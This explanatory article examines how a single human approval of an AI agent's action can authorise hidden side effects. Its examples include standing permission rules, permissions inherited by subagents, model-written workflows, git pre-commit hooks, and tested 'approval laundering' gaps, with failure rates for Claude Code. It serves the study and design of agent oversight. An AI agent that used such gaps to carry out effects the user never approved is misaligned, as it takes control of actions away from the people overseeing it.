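# Bundled Side Effects in a Single Human Approval of an AI Agent's Action

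## What does one approval of an agent's action cover?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, such as a command line, an email account or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which can only produce text, an agent can change files, send messages and spend money. It usually works in a loop, taking a step, reading the result and picking the next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's programming agent, gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

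The model only writes out requests to run commands or use tools. Each request is a *tool call*, and the program around the model that carries it out is the *harness*. The harness also determines when to pause for a person's permission, and the message requesting that permission is an *approval prompt*.

Approval prompts tend to be short. An example in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, a line stating that the command requires approval, and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. npm is a package manager for JavaScript, and `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under the name "test". The prompt doesn't show the contents of that file.

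### Effects, side effects and bundles

An *effect* is any change, disclosure or later obligation that results from carrying out an action. A *side effect* here is an effect that the approval prompt does not state, although programmers use the term more loosely for any change that a tool makes outside itself. The same deletion can be a side effect under one prompt and a stated effect under another, so the wording of the prompt matters as much as the program. A *bundled approval* is one decision that authorises several effects which a person could reasonably want to decide separately. This excludes effects such as writing a log entry or taking up some disk space, which almost any command has and nobody wants to approve separately.

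In an invented example, a developer working with an agent on a software library sees the approval prompt "Run the release script for version 2.0". If the developer clicks yes, the script pushes the code to the team's shared repository, publishes a package in a public registry, emails 2,400 subscribers, deletes an old test database, and schedules a nightly job that repeats the push and the publication. Developers who read "release" may well expect the push and the publication, but few would expect the deletion or the nightly job.

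Four kinds of effect are worth keeping apart. Immediate effects happen while the command runs, and deferred effects happen later, when the prompt is long gone. External effects leave the machine. Irreversible effects are those that nobody can undo. One step can belong to several kinds at once, as the script shows:

| Step of the invented script | When | Leaves the machine? | Can someone undo it? |
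|---|---|---|---|
| Push code to the shared repository | Immediate | Yes | Mostly, though colleagues may already have copied it |
| Publish the package | Immediate | Yes | Hardly, once strangers have installed it |
| Email 2,400 subscribers | Immediate | Yes | No |
| Delete the old test database | Immediate | No, if it sits on the developer's own computer | Only from a backup |
| Schedule the nightly job | Deferred | Yes, at every run | The schedule yes, the packages already published hardly |

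*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for agents' actions, grades whether an action is external separately from whether it is irreversible. The two are easy to confuse because the most alarming actions are both. Deleting a file counts as irreversible but local. Creating a calendar event counts as reversible, and whether it is external depends on whether the call lists an outside participant, so the name of a tool doesn't always show how far its effect reaches. For rescheduling an event, even the text of the call isn't enough, and someone has to look up who is attending.

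Reversibility also comes in degrees. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) coarsely divides tools into those that only compute, those that only read, those whose changes someone can correct later, and those whose changes nobody can take back. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve classes of action, in which opening a proposed code change is reversible, merging it is semi-reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse, and moving funds is irreversible. The five classes in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) are based on what the acting party can restore or compensate for after a successful call, so the same deletion can fall into different classes depending on the backups. The paper also warns that an action someone can compensate for may still hurt people before the compensation arrives. The release script spans several grades on any of these scales,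 and a single label for the whole script would have to be the least reversible of them.

Claude Code shows why external effects should have their own column. It takes a snapshot of each file before the agent edits it, so the user can rewind. Anthropic notes that the snapshots do not cover remote systems such as databases and deployments, so permission is the main protection for those.

Deferred effects are the hardest to notice because the approved step may look harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes an example in Claude Code, which can use an *automatic reviewer*. This is software, usually another AI model, that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. By default, the reviewer blocks a commit (a saved change to the code) if the change would send secrets out of the repository when an automated process later runs it, even if the commit itself does not start that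 process.

### What products ask people to approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) uses public documentation to survey 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen had runtime approval, where the system pauses while a person allows or refuses an operation. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may access, and 14 let them write rules for the agent's behaviour.

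The survey compares approval designs along six dimensions: what the person approves, how finely the approvals divide the work, what triggers a request, which answers are available, how the product reduces requests, and how much information the person sees. The first and last matter most for bundling, and Wang and colleagues found them badly matched. The most informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after the change, accompany file edits and plans. Most production prompts concern a single command and show it as one line of raw text, and the survey found that these prompts give the least information.

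A single tool call is the smallest unit that products commonly ask a person to approve. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, asks less often. By default it works in a sandbox with no network access and write access only to the current project, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that it requests approval when a command has to go beyond those limits. The release script needs the network, so it would trigger a request. One approval would then cover the push, the publication and the emails, because all three use the same connection.

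Developers who build their own agents can choose where to pause for approval. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes holding an entire task, such as an expense claim, until someone approves it, and pausing a model-written program only at the line that opens an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub. The guide advises developers to show "exactly what the action will do, including all arguments". Showing all the arguments may not show what the action will do. The release script takes one argument, the version number, and displaying it reveals none of the five effects.

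Some products ask the user to approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent proposes changes without editing the source code, and the user accepts the plan or sends it back. The way the user accepts it also determines how the harness handles later actions. One option starts the work under the automatic reviewer, and another keeps a prompt for each edit. Devin, a programming agent from Cognition, asks for approval of the plan and again of the finished code. People seem to push back more on plans than on individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual permission requests. But a plan only describes the work, and a single line of it, such as "release version 2.0", could cover many actions.

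The `npm test` prompt also offers broader approvals. Choosing "don't ask again" creates a *standing permission*, an approval that also covers later actions. Claude Code saves it as a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. Claude Code offers this choice only when the prompt can show everything it would allow. But the rule matches the text of a command. If a colleague later adds a step to what `npm test` runs, the text stays the same, so the rule still matches and no prompt appears for the new step.

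At its broadest, one decision covers a whole session. Codex has a setting that turns off approval prompts, Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all of them, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent accepts permissions for a whole session. The auto mode answer on the `npm test` prompt partly does this, because it approves the command and also hands later actions in the session to the automatic reviewer. Three adjacent answers on that prompt therefore authorise a single command, a family of commands in all future sessions, or a change in who checks the rest of the work.

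This last option has since become the default in Claude Code. Anthropic began the switch in August 2026, and current versions start interactive sessions with automatic review on, on every plan. The April survey, which predates the change, found no production system that used a model to check actions against the user's intent. Claude Code's reviewer now does roughly that, with the person as a fallback after it repeatedly blocks actions.

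### What happened in five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested what five products asked users in practice. The products were Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT in chat mode and ChatGPT in agent mode. In late May and early June 2026, they set up each agent in a clean environment, granted a few permissions where the product had any, and gave it tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the permission and tested whether the withdrawal had worked.

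In chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that a permission governed, and the researchers found no way to give it in advance. Agent mode, in which the model operates a remote browser, had no permission settings. There, the agent took actions without asking that needed approval in chat mode, such as opening Gmail.

Claude's chatbot offered three settings per permission: always allow, blocked, and "Needs approval". Even when set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the tool call marked as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. The harm was slight, because the user had asked for a draft and a draft is easy to delete. It is more troubling that no setting would have made the chatbot ask first, so a user could only prevent unapproved drafts by blocking the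 tool.

In Claude Cowork, permission to delete files in a folder lasted longer than the prompt suggested. The prompt's warning implied that the permission would end with the task, but the old session kept it and could use it again whenever the user reopened that session. The researchers found no way to revoke the permission inside the app. Codex was more transparent about its automatic reviewer, which was off until the user turned it on, but turning it on applied it to every tool in the session.

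The walkthroughs covered only five closed-source products from two companies, and such products change within weeks, so the results do not indicate how common these faults are. They do show that a person can read a prompt or a setting correctly and still be wrong about what it permits.

### Why a bundle differs from a harmful request

The prompt in the invented example reads "Run the release script for version 2.0". The developer can read every word, know that version 2.0 is ready, correctly judge from what is on the screen that it should go out, and still send 2,400 emails that a colleague wanted to hold until Monday. If the prompt had read "Delete the test database and email all subscribers", a developer who did not want that could have refused, and clicking yes anyway would have been an error of attention or judgement.

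*Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) uses the term "approval laundering" for cases where a stored record correctly identifies the command that the harness started but omits effects that the command's implementation triggers. This can happen without an attacker, since the mechanisms in the study were documented workflows in public software projects. The researchers privately reported their findings about approval records to the makers of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code.

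Telling people to read more carefully may help against a plainly harmful request, but it does little against a bundle, because the prompt would look the same if the release script contained only its first two steps. Statistics on harm rarely separate these two problems. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Some of those users presumably overlooked a danger that the prompt showed, and others approved something it did not show, but the figure does not include the proportions.

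A developer who knows the release script may want all five effects and would resent five prompts, but a click on yes looks the same whether or not the developer knew about the emails. Anthropic applies a stricter test to permission that users type out than to a click on yes under a one-line prompt. When the automatic reviewer blocks an action, the user can allow it in a chat message, but according to Anthropic the message has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" does not permit overwriting a repository's shared history unless the user also names the branch. To allow the commit of a change that would leak a secret when it later runs, the user has to name what happens when it runs as well as the commit.

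## How do several effects end up behind one click?

Several ordinary features of agents and their tools hide effects from users at the moment of approval, so a user can name what an action will do only if they already know. These features hide effects even without an attacker, and most exist to save people typing or interruptions.

### Several commands in one line

A shell, the program that runs typed commands, lets a user join commands with operators such as `&&`, which starts the second command if the first succeeds. Agents often join commands this way too. *Stop asking me* (2026), a programmer's account of configuring Claude Code, gives the example of a single line that switches to a project's folder, fetches new commits from the server, lists them and cuts the list to five entries. It makes sense to review those steps together, but if the line ended with a command that published something,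 a person who wanted only the earlier steps would have to refuse the whole line, perhaps with a note telling the agent why.

A chain is the most transparent kind of bundle, because its text shows every command the agent wrote. Harnesses split chains into their parts, but mainly to decide whether to ask for approval at all. Claude Code splits a line at `&&`, semicolons, pipes and similar operators. According to Anthropic, it runs the line without a prompt only if every part is either allowed by a rule or read-only. *Permission Rules*, from the documentation of CodeBuddy, another programming agent, describes the same policy.

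Codex splits a line of shell commands only if the chain is simple. OpenAI's *Rules* uses the example `git add . && rm -rf /`, in which the first command marks files for the next commit and the second tries to delete everything on the computer. Codex checks the two separately, so a rule that allows the first doesn't allow the second. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a redirection of output to a file, Codex compares the whole script with the rules as a single command, and a rule for `git add` no longer matches.

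When a prompt appears, the person gives one answer for the whole line. In Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" can create several standing permissions, because it saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Approving `git status && npm test` this way saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` only reads data and doesn't need approval. If part of the line moves into a folder outside the project, Claude Code may also save a rule that allows reading that folder.

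### Standing permissions

When a person grants a standing permission, one click approves every future command that matches its rule. The more of the command's text the rule leaves open, the more commands it allows. In Claude Code's rules, an asterisk stands for any text, so `git log *` allows only commands that list past commits, while `git *` allows every git command, including those that publish or discard work. A rule for `python *` is broader still, because Python runs whatever program the agent gives it, and that program could delete files or send email.

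Many people have rules this wide. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had a rule allowing some shell command. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it calls essentially equivalent in practice. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone with a rule had one that permits almost anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for its automatic reviewer, so it had a reason to stress them, but they count settings and clicks, which leaves little room for interpretation.

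*Stop asking me* shows how a careful programmer can end up granting broad permission. He began with templates of more than 80 narrow patterns, one for each tool he used, and spent a week trying different punctuation and wildcards. Chained commands still triggered prompts, so he replaced the whole list with one broad allowance.

Standing rules can also be narrow. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own configuration, which lets common benign commands run outside the sandbox without approval and can block specific dangerous commands or send them for review. But a narrowly worded rule may still allow broad effects. While Claude Code's automatic reviewer is on, the harness suspends the broadest rules, such as those for interpreters, and restores them when the user leaves that mode. Anthropic gives `npm test` as an example of a narrow rule that stays in force, although what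 that command does depends on the project's configuration file.

Snowflake, which sells cloud databases, has an agent called CoCo that lets people allow a tool once, for the rest of the chat, or permanently. But Snowflake warns in its documentation that a stored procedure, a program kept inside the database, may trigger a new prompt even after "Always allow", because the agent can't always determine what the procedure does. CoCo also normally asks before it creates or runs an automation, because automations keep running after the chat ends.

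### Approvals that reach other agents

An agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works separately and reports back. In Claude Code, the built-in subagents inherit the session's permission rules, and a subagent uses the session's permission mode unless its definition sets another. So a developer who allows a command with the current conversation in mind also allows it for subagents that may not have started yet.

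Permission given to a subagent can also extend to the main agent. When a background subagent needs approval, the prompt appears in the main session and names the subagent. Anthropic explains that if the user chooses an option that lasts beyond the one call, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the main conversation. Suppose a subagent called "test-runner" asks to use a tool and the user allows that tool for the session. The user may have been thinking of a helper that only runs tests, but now the main agent can also use the tool without asking.

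Claude Code may also ignore a restriction on a subagent. Someone can define a subagent that has to ask before each action, but if the main session is in auto mode, or in a mode that accepts file edits or skips prompts, the subagent runs in that mode instead. By contrast, Snowflake lists subagents among the CoCo tools that always prompt, whatever mode the user has chosen.

### Plans and programs that the model writes

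When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the answer they choose also sets how closely they will supervise the work. If they started the session with the option to skip permission checks, the main approving answer turns off further prompts for the session. The prompt states this in capital letters, so it is not a side effect. Users can more easily miss that Shift+Tab, which normally switches between permission modes, approves the plan if that prompt is open.

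One approval can cover far more when the plan is a program. Claude Code can write what Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow, a script that starts many subagents and passes results between them. The approval prompt shows the planned phases and has an option to display the script, which few people are likely to read line by line. *What is the risk of Claude Dynamic Workflows*, by the security company PromptArmor, puts the limit at 1,000 agents per run. It also found that the subagents inherited the session's permission mode, although the documentation at the time said they always ran in a mode that automatically accepted only file edits. A user who relied on the documentation would have approved a workflow with more freedom than they expected.

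After a person approves a workflow, its subagents' tool calls still go through the ordinary permission checks. When the automatic reviewer examines those calls, it does not treat the script's instructions to a subagent as a request from the user. But a person may see none of the calls, because Anthropic advises adding the tools that the agents need to the allow rules beforehand to avoid prompts during a long run. A user who does this for one workflow grants permissions that remain in force after it ends.

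The model can also write a program that makes the tool calls itself. For example, ten lines of code might read a list of customers, pick out those with overdue invoices and email each of them. When the program is approved, nobody may know whether it will send three emails or 3,000, because that depends on data it hasn't read yet. Claude Code has a setting for such programs called Code Mode. When it is on, the automatic reviewer examines the code once before it runs and doesn't review the individual calls inside it. Rules that forbid a call or require a prompt still apply to those calls, although Anthropic notes that the model can write shell commands in forms that the rules don't match.

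A system can let models write code without putting several effects behind one click. In Cloudflare's system, the program never receives the keys to the services it uses. It can reach those services only through the runtime, the software that executes the program, which intercepts every call and applies the approval policy before the call goes out. The invoice program could read the customer list without approval, then pause for a person's approval before sending its first email.

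### Descriptions that leave something out

People who can't read a command or are in a hurry depend on the plain-language sentence above it, such as "Run the test suite". If that sentence covers only the main purpose of the action, anything else the action does becomes a side effect, even when the command shows it.

With connected apps, a tool's description can also determine whether a prompt appears. Codex can ask for approval when a tool's labels declare side effects, and OpenAI says that Codex always asks when a tool is labeled "destructive". If a developer labels a calendar tool as read-only, but each event it creates also emails the guests, the user could see neither a prompt nor any mention of the emails.

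### Commands that start other programs

In the cases so far, a long text, a broad rule or a loose summary hides an effect. An effect can also be missing from a short, accurate prompt because the approved command starts another program that the prompt does not mention. The main example is in *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft separate from the similarly named *Agent Approval Laundering*.

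Git, the program that most software projects use to track versions, includes in a commit only the changes that someone has staged, meaning marked for inclusion. A developer edits some scratch notes and deliberately leaves them unstaged. The developer then approves an agent's command, `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves the staged changes with the message "wip". The project has a pre-commit hook, a script that git runs automatically before every commit, and this one runs `git add -A`, which stages every changed file. The agent runs the command exactly as approved, but the commit now includes the notes. If someone later pushes the commit to a shared repository, colleagues can read them.

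This case involved no attack. The hook is a common convention, the agent was doing ordinary refactoring, and the command ran exactly as the developer approved it. Wang points out that a filter for dangerous commands would not stop `git commit`, and that a check on whether the user wanted a commit would pass. The hook was in the repository all along, so nothing changed between the click and the commit.

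Build and test scripts work in the same way. A user can forbid Claude Code to read a password file, but Anthropic explains that this rule does not apply when a permitted command starts a script that opens the file itself. Blocking the script's access requires a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Anthropic does account for hooks in one case. Claude Code prompts the user before moving into another folder and running a git command there, even when both steps only read, because git may run that folder's hooks. The prompt shows the command but doesn't show what the hooks would do.

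### Two kinds of failure, in symbols

Wang separates the approval from the later call, because a person can approve a rule such as `npm run test *` before any specific command exists. The approval is a grant *G*, made up of the person who gave it, the agent and session it was given to, the tool, and a scope, which is the text or pattern that the person allowed. The call *c* consists of the agent and session that make it, the tool, and the arguments, which here are the full text of the command. Four more pieces complete the notation:

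- D(G, c) is true if the call falls within the grant.
- σ is the state of the machine when the call runs, including its hooks and configuration files.
- E(c, σ) is the set of everything that the call then reads, changes or sets off.
- Perm(G, c) is the set of effects that the text of the grant licenses.

An approval fails if the harness runs the call without asking again and at least one of these holds:

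not D(G, c), or E(c, σ) ⊈ Perm(G, c)

The left-hand condition describes a call outside the grant, as when a subagent uses permission that a person gave to the main agent. The right-hand condition describes a permitted call with at least one effect that the grant's text does not allow. In the git case, the call matches the grant character for character, so D(G, c) is true, but E(c, σ) includes committing the notes and Perm(G, c) does not. Deleting the hook changes σ and removes the extra effect, but leaves *G* and *c* unchanged. The problem therefore cannot be detected from the call's text, and Wang's approval token, a defence that checks a call's recorded details, does not catch it.

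Neither condition covers a misleading description. A call can stay within the grant and have only licensed effects even if the person misunderstood what they were granting, so Wang treats whether the prompt was accurate as a separate question.

A lot depends on what Perm(G, c) contains, and Wang chose the rule that decides this. Under that rule, a grant permits what its text names and what the command directly produces. For each test, Wang excluded one effect that came about only through something the text never mentions. Wang reasons that a person reviews the text of the prompt and shouldn't be assumed to have read every configuration file behind it. A developer who installed the hook could fairly object that they know what a commit does in their own project and approved exactly that. Wang did not ask any developers what they thought their approvals covered, so the tests measure departures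 from a stated policy, not from anyone's understanding.

### How often the gap opened in tests

Wang tested Claude Code with one fixed model and no person at the keyboard, using permissions set beforehand in place of a person's approval. Each environment had an ordinary task and a planted marker, usually in a file, that an effect beyond the permission would touch. The test of command descriptions instead compared each description with the file the command touched. Each test had 19 or 20 valid runs.

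| Wang's name for the gap | What happened when it opened | Runs | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command read a file that the rule did not mention | 20 of 20 | 100% (84–100%) |
| Argument | The hook added the scratch notes to the approved commit | 9 of 20 | 45% (26–66%) |
| Temporal | A rule standing for a decision in an earlier session took effect without a new prompt | 20 of 20 | 100% (84–100%) |
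| Delegation | A subagent ran a script that only the main agent had permission to run | 18 of 19 | 95% (75–99%) |
| Semantic | The description did not name the file that the command touched | 2 of 20 | 10% (3–30%) |

The 45% measures how often the agent issued the approved commit, not how reliable the hook was. The agent issued that commit in nine runs, and the notes went in every time. In ten others it tried a more narrowly worded commit, such as one limited to the file it had been working on. Claude Code refused these because their text didn't match the permission, which covered only the broader commit that included the notes. In the last run the agent never tried to commit.

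In one of the nine runs, the agent added `&& git status` to the approved command. Wang counts this as a call outside the grant and suggests that Claude Code tolerates extra text after an approved command. A more innocent possibility, based on Anthropic's documentation, is that Claude Code split the line into separate commands and allowed `git status` because that command only reads.

The two highest rates after scope mostly reflect documented behaviour. Anthropic tells users that a saved rule applies to future sessions, and it did in all 20 temporal runs. Wang simulated the earlier approval by writing the rule into the settings, rather than recording a real approval in one session and its reuse in another. Subagents also inherit permissions by design, and in the delegation test the script did what it would have done for the main agent. These results count as failures only under Wang's rule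 that permission belongs to one agent in one session unless the person extends it. People who click "don't ask again" may want their permission to extend further, at least to their own later sessions.

The 10% figure for descriptions is weak evidence of whether people understand them, because Wang's software only checked whether the description mentioned any part of the file's name. A description can name the file but misstate what will happen to it, or omit the name and still be clear.

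Results were mixed for a sixth class, in which the agent uses a different tool. In all 19 valid runs, Claude Code refused to treat permission to fetch pages from one website as permission to reach another address through the shell, but it did not detect another kind of substitution.

Wang built the environments to contain the gaps, so the rates do not estimate how often such gaps occur in ordinary use. That depends on how many projects have hooks like this one and how often people have unstaged changes they want to keep out of a commit, and the study measured neither. It does show that the harness generally does not detect a gap when one is present. The intervals are probably too narrow even for these set-ups. They assume independent runs, but every run loaded instructions from plug-ins and a summary of an earlier session.

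The scope figure also needed a correction. Wang's first scoring gave 16 of 20 because it counted a run as safe if Claude Code had refused any call in it, even when another call had already read the planted file. A manual check of a few runs revealed the mistake.

Wang tried to repeat the tests on Codex but could not, because in the version tested, the mode for running Codex from a script appeared to have no approval step for individual calls. Once a user had chosen a sandbox setting, Codex ran everything the setting allowed, so no call had its own approval that its effects could exceed.

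## Does consent to an action extend to everything it does?

Wang had to choose a rule for what a grant permits before scoring the git tests. Medical ethicists have debated a similar question for decades, because patients who signed a form for one procedure later learned that a surgeon or laboratory had done something the form didn't mention.

### Consent to a description

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), treats consent as a propositional attitude, a state of mind directed at a statement, like belief or hope. A patient consents first to a description of what a doctor will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* likewise defines consent as given to another person's act "under a certain description".

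A gardener can hope for rain without hoping for the flooded cellar it will cause. O'Neill argues that consent works the same way. Someone who consents to A without noticing that it entails B has not necessarily consented to B. Likewise, someone who consents to C without knowing that it causes D has not necessarily consented to D, even if the causal link is well known.

O'Neill's example is Alder Hey, an English children's hospital where staff kept organs from children who had died. Some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue and objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill concludes that the parents were right as a point of logic, although a defender of the hospital could say that permission to remove tissue implied permission to remove organs, since organs consist of tissue. She had already argued in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that consent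 does not transfer even to closely related statements.

The developer in the release-script example consents to "Run the release script for version 2.0". Running the script deletes the test database, but a developer who doesn't know that has not consented to the deletion. A colleague who wrote the script might click yes on the same prompt and consent to all five effects. On O'Neill's account, what a person consents to depends partly on what they know, whereas Wang's rule depends only on the grant and the command. A harness can't determine what the person knows, so at best it can show the relevant facts before the person clicks.

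People can be responsible for effects they never agreed to. A developer who approves a script without reading it may be careless, and contract law often binds people to terms they signed without reading.

### Where consent can stop

Taken strictly, the view that people consent only to what they have in mind seems to imply that nobody has ever fully consented to anything, because every action has endless consequences. A prompt that tried to list them all would also be useless. O'Neill accepts both points. She thinks the quest for perfect specificity is bound to fail because anyone can keep adding detail to a description. Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* that more specific consent is not always ethically better. O'Neill notes that long consent forms may reassure administrators, because they protect against lawsuits, but backfire if patients come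 to see consent as ticking boxes.

The objection would succeed only if every effect required consent. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* explains that Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a waiver, which sets aside particular ethical requirements, in a limited way, so that someone may do what would otherwise be unacceptable. An effect that breaches no requirement therefore needs no consent. The release script can write a line to a log on the developer's own computer without anyone's consent, but deleting a database that colleagues still use needs the consent of someone entitled to give it. People will disagree about cases in between, such as a script that reports usage statistics to its maker, but that disagreement is about what the developer is owed and doesn't depend on how long the list of effects is.

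In O'Neill's view, consent is meant to give people reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. So she suggests giving patients a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more and an easy way to withdraw consent. An approval prompt could copy this with a short summary, an expandable list of effects and an undo button.

This would only partly help with the release script. People tend to ask for more detail when they are suspicious, and "Run the release script" gives them no reason to be. O'Neill argues that a patient who decides on limited information has judged it to be enough, but that judgement is worth little if nothing in the summary indicates how much it leaves out. Withdrawing consent doesn't help with effects that nobody can reverse. O'Neill concedes this for surgery, since a removed appendix can't be put back. The 2,400 emails can't be unsent either,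 which is a reason to name them in the summary even if the push, which is easier to reverse, stays in the expandable list.

On Tom Dougherty's stricter account, consent is valid only if the person has understood the relevant information, including risks, benefits and alternatives. On O'Neill's argument, the developer consented to the release but not to the deletion. On Dougherty's account, not knowing about the deletion could invalidate the consent to the release as well. *Contentment is not consent*, which applies Dougherty's account to the law on mental capacity, also stresses that a refusal has force even when the person could not have given valid consent. By analogy, a harness can act on a refusal from someone who has read nothing, even though that person's approval may authorize very little.

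### What medicine separates

Doctors and researchers have developed several compromises between asking for one signature that covers everything and asking for a signature on every detail. The first four in the table come from research, where the usual question is what scientists may do with tissue or data, and the last comes from treatment.

| Model | What it separates | Why | Rough equivalent for an agent |
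|---|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Each study or use | The donor decides about a purpose that is already known | A question for each effect |
| Tiered consent | Kinds of use, such as academic and commercial research | Many donors object only to some kinds | A choice for each kind of effect, such as publishing or deleting |
| Broad consent | Research in general from other uses, with a committee reviewing each later study | Nobody can name the future studies yet | A standing permission with an automatic reviewer |
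| Dynamic consent | Decisions made at different times, usually through a website | Research plans and donors' minds change | A settings page, plus a new request when the work changes |
| Disclosure of material risks | Important risks and alternatives from other information | The patient has to choose between treatments | A prompt that names serious side effects and a way to avoid them |

Broad consent is often the practical choice for stored tissue because, as O'Neill points out, the donor may be dead or impossible to find by the time someone proposes a new study. But it relies on a committee to review each study. A standing permission for `python *` is at least as broad, and without an automatic reviewer there may be nobody to check each use.

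The public seems to accept broad consent, though less readily than specific consent. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026) asked about 220 people to judge a hypothetical woman's consent to donating eggs to research. On a seven-point scale, they rated her consent 6.49 when she had specific information, 5.79 when she had broad information and 4.87 when she had none. The ratings fell gradually as she had less information, with no sharp drop from valid to invalid. Someone who has just learned that a script deleted their database may judge more harshly than people considering a hypothetical donor.

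Doctors often can't split an operation into optional parts, so the law concentrates on what they must tell the patient. Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015) concerned a diabetic woman whose obstetrician had not told her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. They did, and the baby was left with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Doctors must also explain reasonable alternatives, in this case a caesarean. A harness could approximate the reasonable-person standard with a fixed list of serious effects. The particular-patient standard is harder to approximate because the harness would need context, such as that a colleague wants the emails held until Monday.

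Surgeons sometimes discover mid-operation that a patient needs more surgery than planned. *Patients' Consent to Operations* (1896) discusses Beatty v. Cullingworth, in which a surgeon had removed both of a patient's ovaries although only one was known beforehand to be diseased. When she sued, he argued that she had left the operation in his hands and that what he did was necessary, and he won. The article supports his position, partly because surgeons often can't tell the condition of the organs until they see them. A surgeon also can't easily wake the patient to ask, whereas an agent that discovers an unexpected effect halfway through a task can usually pause and ask the user. "The user left it to me" is therefore a weaker defense for an agent.

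### Purposes in data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has rules about grouped consent that apply when an organisation relies on a person's consent to use their data. Under Article 7(2), a request for consent inside a longer document must be in plain language and clearly distinguishable from other matters. Any part of the person's declaration that infringes the regulation does not bind them.

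The regulation's recitals, which help interpret its articles, also address grouping. Under Recital 32 (European Union, *GDPR Recitals*, 2016), consent should cover all processing for the same purpose or purposes, and processing with several purposes needs consent for all of them. Electronic requests for consent should also not be unnecessarily disruptive. Recital 43 presumes that consent is not free if people can't consent separately to different processing operations where separate consent would be appropriate.

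*Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, describes a retailer that uses one request to ask whether it may email customers with marketing and share their details with other companies in its group. The EDPB considers this consent invalid because the two purposes need separate answers. But one consent can cover sharing with several partners if the retailer names each of them and they all use the details for the same purpose. If the purpose changes, the organisation generally has to ask again. For example, a cable network that collected viewing habits to recommend films needs new consent before it lets other companies use them for targeted advertising.

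Grouping by purpose produces fewer questions than grouping by effect, but the number depends on how broadly someone may define a purpose. The push, the publication and the emails in the release script arguably serve the release of version 2.0, so one consent could cover all three. The deletion serves a different purpose. The EDPB's guidelines cite earlier advice that "marketing purposes" and "improving users' experience" are usually too vague without more detail, and "release" may be too vague as well.

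These rules still stand. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A month later, Duball (2026) reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that final negotiations had not begun and that the responsible commissioner hoped for Parliament's position in early 2027. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes changes on matters such as AI training, sensitive data and cookies, but none to Article 7. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the cookie proposals as fewer banners, one-click answers and preferences saved in the browser. These would reduce how often websites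 ask for consent, but a website that still needs consent for two purposes would have to keep the two requests separate.

### Four changes and one vote at Apple

American company law has a rule against bundling that applies even when voters know everything in the bundle. Shareholders who don't attend a company's annual meeting can vote by proxy, on a card the company sends out. Rule 14a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the card to offer a separate choice on "each separate matter", even if the matters are related or depend on one another. When the SEC adopted the rule in 1992, it said that shareholders should be able to tell the board what they think of each matter, and that nobody should have to accept something they oppose because it comes in a package.

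The rule does not define "separate matter", so in *Greenlight Capital, L.P. et al v. Apple, Inc* (2013), Judge Richard Sullivan had to decide whether one proposal contained more than one. Apple had asked for a single vote on four changes to its articles of incorporation. They would make way for majority voting in director elections, end the board's power to issue preferred shares without shareholder approval, give ordinary shares a nominal value of $0.00001, and remove obsolete provisions. Greenlight, a hedge fund with 1.3 million Apple shares, supported at least two of the changes but opposed the one on preferred shares because it wanted Apple to issue some. Apple refused to split the proposal.

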